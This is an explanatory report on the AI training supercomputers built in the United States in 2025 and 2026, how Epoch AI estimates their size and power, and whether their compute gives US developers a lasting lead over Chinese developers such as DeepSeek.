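# The AI training supercomputers of 2025 and the US lead over China

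## The question and the terms it needs

An AI training supercomputer is a set of specialised chips at one site, networked closely enough to train a single AI model together. From 2024 on, US companies built supercomputers several times larger than any before. Chinese companies had fewer and mostly weaker chips, partly because US law restricts what they can buy, yet several kept releasing models that came close to the American ones. Some observers expect the larger machines to give US developers a lead that Chinese companies can't close. Others think hardware matters less than its price suggests.

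### The situation in early 2025

The largest known training supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had installed in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put it at 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reported that the original build took 122 days. By February, xAI had used the machine to train its Grok 3 model (Buntz, 2025, *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*). xAI and its rivals were already working on larger sites. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and China had 15%, though the dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of what existed.

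On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released a model named R1. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, R1 was roughly as good as the best US models of mid-2024. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, had lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. Investors seem to have concluded that good models would need fewer Nvidia chips than they had thought. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, called the fall baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that companies that find a cheaper way to train a model normally spend the savings on training a better one.

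The figure that caused the stir came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model underneath R1. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, at a cost of $5.576 million if each chip is priced at $2 an hour. Colossus had a hundred times as many chips. But the cost excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, and DeepSeek reportedly had some 50,000 chips in all. Amodei, who could not confirm the 50,000 figure, guessed that such a fleet was within a factor of two or three of what the major US AI companies had. The gap can therefore be put at a hundred to one, by comparing a single training run with a whole site, or at three to one, by comparing one company's chips with another's. Much of the later argument about DeepSeek confuses these two comparisons.

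### What the chips do

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip can do many of these multiplications at once. It has circuits dedicated to them, uses short, imprecise number formats to save time, and has unusually fast memory to keep the circuits supplied with data.

The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Colossus had a rated speed of 2.0×10^20 FLOP per second, or about 10^15 per chip. If all eight billion people on Earth did one multiplication a second, they would need about a day and a half to match what one such chip can do in a second.

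Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts the figure for DeepSeek's V3 at about 2.9×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out to about 2.9×10^14 operations per second for each chip, less than a third of the rated speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a site's advertised speed is an upper limit.

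Training uses many chips both to save time and because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. V3 has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would fill the memory of more than eight of the chips DeepSeek used, before counting the working data that training adds. Engineers spread the model over a group of chips, which pass intermediate results along, and run many such groups at once, each on its own share of the text. After every step the groups pool their corrections so that all copies of the model stay the same. A slow connection anywhere delays the rest, so 200,000 chips scattered over a country are less useful for training than 200,000 in one building.

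Each stage of a model's life uses chips differently. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and each error leads to a small correction of its parameters. V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, which took about 96% of its chip-hours.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, and simple rules scored them, mainly for correctness. Training then used each answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model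 learns next to nothing from the question. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, a first version, from V3 by reinforcement learning alone. Its training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Much of the chips' work in reinforcement learning is therefore generating answers, which is also what they do in inference, when a finished model runs for its users. One answer takes little computing power, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs an enormous number of them, and the chips that produce them cannot train the next model at the same time. Experiments take up another share of the computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even US companies used only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models.

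### Counting chips, and restricting them

Since chips differ in speed, comparisons need a common unit. The usual one is the H100 equivalent, the processing speed of one Nvidia H100. Most of the chips in Colossus were H100s. RAND converted about three million Huawei dies into roughly one million H100 equivalents; dies are the pieces of silicon from which the Chinese company assembles its AI chips. Some newer counts use Nvidia's later B300, which is worth about 2.5 H100 equivalents. Both units measure only speed. A cluster of older chips with the same total speed draws more electricity and is harder to wire together, so two clusters with the same number of H100 equivalents may not be equally good for training.

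Export controls are US rules that ban the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for it. The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China until the US government closed that gap a year later. Because of these controls, DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and put much effort into working around the slow connections. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money (cited in Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

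DeepSeek also published the parameters of V3 and R1, making them open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders could therefore inspect and test R1 directly, whereas the leading US companies mostly keep their parameters secret and sell access to their models.

### The argument

Amodei's essay of January 2025 gave an early version of the case for a lasting US lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compressed it to four words, "In a word: compute", in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*; "compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) restated it at length in May 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its premises deserve checking against other people's numbers. These versions differ in emphasis, but they all need something like the following:

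1. US developers have far more computing power than Chinese developers.
2. The sites that opened in 2025 and 2026 allow much larger training runs than before.
3. More training compute yields clearly better models.
4. Chinese developers cannot soon reach the same level by other means, such as better methods, rented chips abroad, or training on the outputs of US models (distillation).

Therefore the US lead lasts or grows.

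Premises 1 and 2 are about quantities. Anyone with full access to the companies' records could settle them by counting chips, megawatts and days. Everyone else has to estimate, and also has to specify what they are comparing. In autumn 2026 Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gave the United States roughly seven times China's computing power, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gave it nine times. Both ratios compare countries, but companies build the models, and the gap between companies can differ from the gap between countries. The AI Futures Project started from a national ratio of five to one and supposed that China would pool most of its chips in one project while US chips stayed scattered. On that assumption, the leading American project has only one and a half to two times as much computing power as the Chinese one.

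Premises 3 and 4 are causal claims, so counting chips cannot establish them. Amodei illustrated premise 3 with invented numbers, in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. This rule holds when everything else is equal, but developers keep finding methods that get more capability out of the same training compute, which the field calls improving algorithmic efficiency. In Amodei's example, a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency cuts the cost of training the 40% model to $5 million. If a US model is better than last year's, the larger supercomputer may therefore explain only part of the gain.

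The fourth premise concerns how Chinese developers could respond, and the argument's supporters differ somewhat on it. Anthropic holds that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better methods. The AI Futures Project also thinks that a shortage of chips slows research, but it adds that methods constantly leak between companies through published papers, staff who change jobs, and conversations with the models themselves. It cites this leakage as a reason China is unlikely to pull ahead on methods. The leakage would also make it hard for the United States to stay ahead on methods, and its lead would then have to rest on hardware alone.

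The conclusion can fail even if the first two premises are true. US companies might own most of the world's chips and use the new sites to serve customers, without attempting a training run as large as the sites allow. They might attempt one and get a model that few users notice is better. Or the improvement might be large, but a Chinese developer might reproduce it some months later for much less money. RAND compares chips to production lines in a factory, where a firm with fewer lines makes fewer goods at a higher cost each but can still make one flagship product. It therefore expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 even while the United States kept about ten times the computing power, and it saw the American advantage in how widely the country could use AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly grants that the United States would hold the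 decisive advantage if only computing power and a race to human-level AI mattered, but argues that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and adoption. Both could be right about adoption without affecting the four-premise argument, because its conclusion is about the capability of the best models.

The argument's defenders offered two explanations for DeepSeek's success in early 2025, which looks like a counterexample. Amodei wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so small sums still bought large gains and several companies could afford to make a model like R1 once they had a strong one to start from. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* added that the controls had not yet had their full effect, because Chinese companies were still using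 chips bought earlier and Nvidia had only begun to deliver its next generation. Both explanations are reasonable, and they imply that Chinese models should have fallen further behind once US developers were using the new sites.

How much further ahead the US will be is less clear, because a lead can last without growing. The lead is measured by the lag, the time between a US model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, so the US lead lasts but doesn't become large. In May 2026, Anthropic thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the US government tightened export controls and stopped distillation.

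## The computing sites that opened in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, the largest AI site in the world had the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. At the end of November 2026, the largest had the rated speed of almost 1.5 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, estimated both figures. They appear to support premise 2 but do not settle it, because chips can share a site without being able to train one model together, and an outsider's estimate of what a building contains can be off by hundreds of thousands of chips.

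### What counts as one supercomputer

Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer only if it uses AI chips, sits on one contiguous campus, and starts up with a rated speed at least 1% of that of the fastest AI supercomputer then running. In March 2025 the minimum was about 2,000 H100s, so a cluster like the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 would only just have qualified. By the end of 2026 a new system needed nearly 15,000 H100 equivalents.

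"Data center" is a looser term than "training supercomputer." Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, stand near each other (usually within 10 km) and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together, and a single building counts the same way as a campus. One data center can therefore hold one training supercomputer, several, or none. A company's fleet is all the chips it owns or rents, wherever they are, so it can be much larger than the company's largest supercomputer. For example, Epoch AI's figures for mid-June 2026 add up to about 1.8 million H100 equivalents at 14 Google sites in the US. That was more than any single site in the world had at the time, but the largest of the 14 had only about 310,000.

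Two buildings on the same site are separate supercomputers if they have no fast link between them. This affects which supercomputer counts as the largest in 2025. By Epoch's count, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook Colossus in June 2025. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues later called Colossus the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", excluding Google, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces. Both may be right, since the Indiana buildings may not have been working as one machine, or may not all have been running.

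Fast links can also make it hard to tell whether distant buildings are one supercomputer or several. Microsoft connects its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin through a dedicated optical network so that they can share training work, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Together they would have about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, more than any single site except Colossus 2. They count as two supercomputers here because they are on separate campuses and because, according to Epoch AI, developers have so far shown training across several campuses only at smaller scales. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is harder to classify. Meta connects its own halls, a set of tents and nearby rented space into one training cluster that stretches the length of a business park, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's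 Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Prometheus is one supercomputer if that network works as Meta intends.

A site that mostly runs models for users still qualifies, because the definition concerns what the chips can do together. New Carlisle opened with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for training and running Anthropic's Claude models, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). Outsiders don't know how Anthropic divides the chips between the two, and the division can change from week to week.

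xAI built Colossus, now usually called Colossus 1, and has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Epoch lists the chips' owner as SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity, so the site belongs to SpaceXAI in a count by owner and to Anthropic in a count by user. Anthropic is also the only listed user of New Carlisle, which means it has access to about 1.1 million H100 equivalents across two sites where it owns none of the chips. Whether sites are counted by owner or by user doesn't change the US total, but it matters a good deal when comparing Anthropic with a Chinese developer.

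### The main US sites

The table shows Epoch's estimates for the end of November 2026. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Each date is the day the figures start to apply, and several of the dates are also estimates.

| Site | Chip owner | User | Chips | H100 equivalents | IT power (MW) | Cost ($ billion) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
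| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | about 47 | late Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 31.2 | 1 Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 | 39.3 | 19 Oct 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 770,000 | 676 | 25.6 | 30 Nov 2026 |
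| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | Nvidia B200 | 769,000 | 636 | 24.1 | 14 Jun 2026 |
| Google Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google | Google TPUs | 637,000 | under 473 | under 18 | Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | Nvidia B200 | 446,000 | 369 | 14.0 | 16 Apr 2026 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 276,000 | 340 | 12.9 | 7 Nov 2025 |
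| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | none yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | under construction |

Epoch AI has published two sizes for Colossus 2. Its *Colossus 2*, updated on 12 August, gives 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100 equivalents, as does a 27 November version of Epoch AI's overview. By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised the figures to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, and the table uses these latest figures. The increase has about the same ratio of power to speed as the B300 chips that SpaceXAI had added earlier in the year, so Epoch AI probably counted more chips rather than re-rating the old ones. It is unclear whether the additional chips had just arrived or had been there for some time.

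The sites rank differently by IT power than by computing power. New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing power, because its Trainium2 chips do less work per watt. New Carlisle uses about 1.27 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, and Abilene uses about 0.81. Epoch AI's overview gives Pryor's computing power but not its electricity use. Pryor was not among the five sites with the most IT power, so it must have had less than the fifth site's 473 MW.

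Epoch estimates the figures in the cost column from each site's IT power because it doesn't observe what the companies paid. It multiplies the power by about $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. The $47 billion for Colossus 2 is that rate applied to its new size. When Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips, Epoch's total of $10.5 billion implied about $7.2 billion for the hardware, close to Pilz and colleagues' independent estimate of $7 billion.

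### Estimating a site from its cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and a site with hundreds of megawatts of chips needs cooling equipment too large to hide. This is the basis of the method described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch's staff look for rows of fans beside or on top of a building, along with backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, measure the fans, and apply a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The calculation is then

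IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch infers from sales records which chips the owner was probably installing at the time. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network power. To get H100 equivalents, it multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and divides by the speed of an H100.

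Where the owner has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch does not need to use the fans for its estimate. Each building at Abilene has about 50,000 Nvidia chips and 103 MW of IT power, or about 2 kW per chip. SpaceX gave chip counts and power for Colossus 2 in the filing for its stock market listing. Permits also help, because a builder normally needs an air quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but at the largest sites it is now often much lower than peak demand.

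Epoch tested the model on a building at Google's Omaha site that had seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. In all the cases where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Fairwater Atlanta, that gives a range of about 450 to 890 MW.

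The larger mistakes tend to come from misreading a site. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. The method can't be used at New Carlisle, which has no cooling equipment outside its buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on permits, chip data and the state of the roofs and generators.

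Opening dates are harder to establish than sizes. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts work 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power is visibly missing. In April 2026 it estimated that Abilene had 0.6 gigawatts running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that this estimate was halved to 0.3 gigawatts of facility power after Oracle posted that 200 megawatts of computing equipment was operational. In the autumn, Epoch's estimate instead lagged behind Oracle's report. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the site from 509,000 to 764,000 H100 equivalents only on 28 October, and to 1,019,000 four days later. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* infers their opening dates from how long an earlier building took.

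### The record since 2024

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of the sites that had held the record for computing power. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. New Carlisle took the record with 300,000 in June 2025, lost it in October to Fairwater Atlanta at about 370,000, and regained it in December with 470,000. The list shows Prometheus taking the record in February 2026 with 490,000, New Carlisle regaining it in March with 690,000, and Prometheus regaining it in May with 760,000.

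The last of these figures was too high. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, puts the site at only 419,000 in May, a little over half the earlier estimate. Meta had put up a row of tents that looked complete from above but were not yet running. An infrared drone video from 31 August showed warm roof vents on four of six tents and about 69% of the neighbouring gas plant's capacity in operation, which put Prometheus at 536,000 by that date. On the revised figures, Prometheus never held the record, and New Carlisle kept it from December 2025 until June 2026.

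The evidence for New Carlisle's June 2025 entry is also weak. Epoch inferred it from roofs that had been complete for over five months, and Amazon did not confirm nearly 500,000 chips until October. If the chips started running only in October, Colossus 1 was the largest site through most of 2025, with 276,000 H100 equivalents after an expansion in July.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that the Georgia site doubled to 769,000 in mid-June 2026. Colossus 2 doubled to 1,112,000 at almost the same time and has held the record since. It is now at 1,475,000, more than 40% larger than Abilene, the second-largest site.

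Epoch AI calculated from its June list that the record had grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Because the list had only ten data points, Epoch AI reran the calculation a thousand times with random errors added to the sizes and dates, and most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The correction to Prometheus makes little difference to the trend, since growth from 100,000 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026 is also a doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power grew more slowly, doubling every ten months, because newer chips do more per watt.

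### The trend since 2019

Two years is a short period, and these two coincide with an investment boom. Pilz and colleagues studied six years. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, and found about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They estimated each one's rated speed, cost and power from its chips. To measure growth among the fastest systems, they fitted trends to the 57 that had ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

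| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Rated speed | 2.5× (doubling every nine months) |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× |

About half of the growth came from buying more chips and half from buying better ones. This trend describes the top ten machines as a group. The single fastest machine improved more slowly, because Summit, the US government machine at Oak Ridge that led in 2019, was unusually large for its time. Six years later, Colossus was just over 50 times as fast, a doubling about every 13 months. Summit was used mainly for science. Companies' share of the total computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and they built their machines to train and sell AI models.

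The researchers calculated the study's national shares (75% American, 15% Chinese) by adding up the rated speeds of 470 systems by location. These shares are less certain than the growth rates. The dataset includes about half of the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs, but a much smaller part of the world's AI chips. The gaps are uneven, since Google, for example, publishes very little about where its chips are. The researchers still think the shares are broadly representative. They note that you can't infer who uses a machine from its location, because many of these systems are for rent over the internet.

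If the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Its speed of 2×10^22 FLOP per second would be a hundred times that of Colossus in March 2025 and equal to that of about 20 million H100s. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 had roughly the same combined computing power.

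So far the trend has held. Growth of 2.5 times a year from Colossus in March 2025 would give about one million H100 equivalents at the end of November 2026, and Colossus 2 is well above that. The largest expansion dated 2028 also fits. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW of IT power at that site by May 2028, and a yearly doubling that reaches 9 gigawatts in mid-2030 would mean about 2.2 gigawatts in mid-2028. After that the known plans fall short. The trend requires more than 6 gigawatts by the end of 2029, but Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch expects to grow that year, would reach about 2. Larger sites may still appear, because Epoch includes only sites where construction has begun, and builders have lately gone from bare land to a gigawatt in one to four years. Pilz and colleagues thought that the industry could probably find the chips and the money,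 and expected electricity to be the main obstacle.

### One gigawatt, planned and actual

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites that would probably reach one gigawatt in 2026, and gave a month for each. That forecast uses facility power, which is all the power a site can draw, including for cooling. The figures Epoch now publishes for each site are mostly IT power. Epoch converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by 1.2 by default for the big cloud companies, which run efficient buildings, and by 1.4 for everyone else.

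IT power and facility power can't be compared directly. In November 2026 Abilene had about 1.15 gigawatts of facility power but 824 megawatts of IT power, so the IT figure alone can look like a missed target. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* mistakenly describes Epoch's timeline as showing when each campus will reach a gigawatt of IT power, rather than facility power. Some builders quote IT power and others quote facility power. Vantage, which is building another Texas site for OpenAI, advertises 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power.

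The next table lists facility power for every site. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus have ranges because cloud or internet giants use buildings there that other firms built, so either ratio could apply.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, end of Nov 2026 | Facility power, end of Nov 2026 | Passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | about 1.2 GW | March 2026 |
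| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | about 1.7 GW | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW | no |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW | no |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | about 1.2 GW | November 2026 |

Three of the five sites reached a gigawatt within the year, two to four months late. Fairwater Atlanta is complete, as far as Epoch knows, and will stay below a gigawatt unless Microsoft extends it. Prometheus should reach a gigawatt between January and July 2027, depending on the ratio. Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have passed a gigawatt of IT power. Given Epoch's error margins, a two-month delay could be an error in the date, but the delay at Prometheus is too long to be explained that way.

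In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt training cluster. But 3DTested reported that Epoch had looked at the cooling equipment and found about 350 MW of capacity, too little even in winter for the 550,000 chips that xAI advertised. The site passed a gigawatt in June, almost 16 months after workers began clearing the land. That was slower than the 12 months xAI had projected, but still very fast. Epoch's forecast of the site's eventual size, 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, was close to the present 1,475,000.

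Later projects have fallen further behind schedule. Microsoft opened the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin in April 2026, a month later than Epoch had forecast, and Epoch now expects the whole site to be completed in May 2028 instead of September 2027. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

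Difficulty getting electricity explains much of the delay, as Pilz and colleagues expected. Several builders have put up their own gas plants because connecting to the grid takes too long. At Prometheus, a group of finished tents stood idle in August because the plant meant to supply them had not started. SpaceXAI runs Colossus 2 on gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 of them in May. The civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups sued xAI for running turbines without permits, and xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The wait is longest at Hyperion, where satellite images from September 2026 show three of the nine buildings complete. In *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI expects no computing there until the end of 2028, when two gas plants next to the site are due to start.

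## How much larger a training run these sites allow

A developer with a whole site to itself could work out its largest possible training run from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

A cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, has a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved), it would do 3.5×10^19 useful operations per second. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would total about 2.7×10^26 FLOP. In the same time, 300,000 H100 equivalents would do 8.2×10^26 FLOP, and a million would do 2.7×10^27.

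### Number format, utilisation and time

The speed of 10^15 assumes that the chip stores each number in 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers an H100 is about twice as fast, at 1.979×10^15 FLOP per second, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data from memory. Epoch AI bases its H100 equivalents on the 8-bit speed and believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If so, all three results double.

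In practice the gain may be smaller. Faster multiplication leaves chips waiting longer for data, and engineers use longer number formats for some sensitive steps because rounding errors can spoil the training. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication in 8-bit numbers, yet its chips averaged only 29% of their 16-bit peak speed, or 15% of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek also had slower connections between chips than US developers have, so its result may be a poor guide to theirs.

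Outsiders have to guess the utilisation of most runs. Pilz and colleagues assumed 40%, and Epoch assumed 30% for a hypothetical very large run. This choice matters less than the number format. In 16-bit format, a run on a million chips would total 3.1×10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 2.3×10^27 at 30%.

The length of a run matters more, since a company can double a run's compute by training for twice as long. According to Pilz and colleagues, the length of the ten largest training runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. This can't continue for long, because chips and methods keep improving, and past a certain length a company does better to start later with better ones. Epoch puts that length at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027.

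The table applies the formula at 35% utilisation. Its last row is Colossus 2 at its size in late November 2026.

| H100 equivalents | 16-bit, 90 days | 8-bit, 90 days | 8-bit, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.7×10^26 | 5.4×10^26 | 1.1×10^27 |
| 300,000 | 8.2×10^26 | 1.6×10^27 | 3.3×10^27 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7×10^27 | 5.4×10^27 | 1.1×10^28 |
| 1,475,000 | 4.0×10^27 | 8.0×10^27 | 1.6×10^28 |

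### Estimates for real models

Training compute can also be calculated from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, if the developer publishes both. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion and by 14.8 trillion gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

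Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for many models and labels each estimate confident, likely or speculative. The last column below compares each estimate with the 2.7×10^27 FLOP of a million-chip run at 16-bit precision.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label | Million-chip run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | likely | 130× |
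| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4×10^24 | confident | 800× |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | likely | 8× |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | speculative | 5× |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | speculative | 41× |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5×10^25 | speculative | 180× |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | likely | 650× |

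Epoch AI is confident in its figure for V3, but that figure is somewhat above the 2.9×10^24 estimated elsewhere. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is much less reliable because it rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch calls vague. Epoch gives no figure for most leading US models of 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Public estimates for 2026 models are even scarcer. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Companies probably trained the models they released in the first half of the year on machines running in late 2025. A machine with 200,000 H100s working in 8-bit format at 40% utilisation would have done about 1.2×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, so runs of around 10^27 FLOP were possible by then.

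At least one company has used the newest sites for a larger model. SpaceX stated in its May filing for a stock market listing that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The site then had about 560,000 H100 equivalents, enough for 3.0×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 8 bits. But Grok 5 could not use all of that capacity, because SpaceX was renting part of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

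### Why the baseline matters

A million-chip training run would be 130 times larger than GPT-4's. Grok 4's run, which xAI carried out on Colossus 1 before the million-chip sites opened, was already about 24 times the size of GPT-4's, so the new sites account for only the remaining factor of five.

The training compute of the leading language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, starting from Grok 4, a leading model would use about 5×10^27 FLOP in December 2026. A million H100 equivalents can perform that much computation in 90 days, but only in 8-bit format. The new sites therefore allow developers to continue this trend, and without them growth would have slowed.

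OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and a run using all of Abilene would use about 40 times as much as GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes the drop to OpenAI's shift of effort to the later stages of training. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use much more compute in those stages, and competition left it little time to do so. Epoch expected the next main model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. These figures cover only the final training run, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

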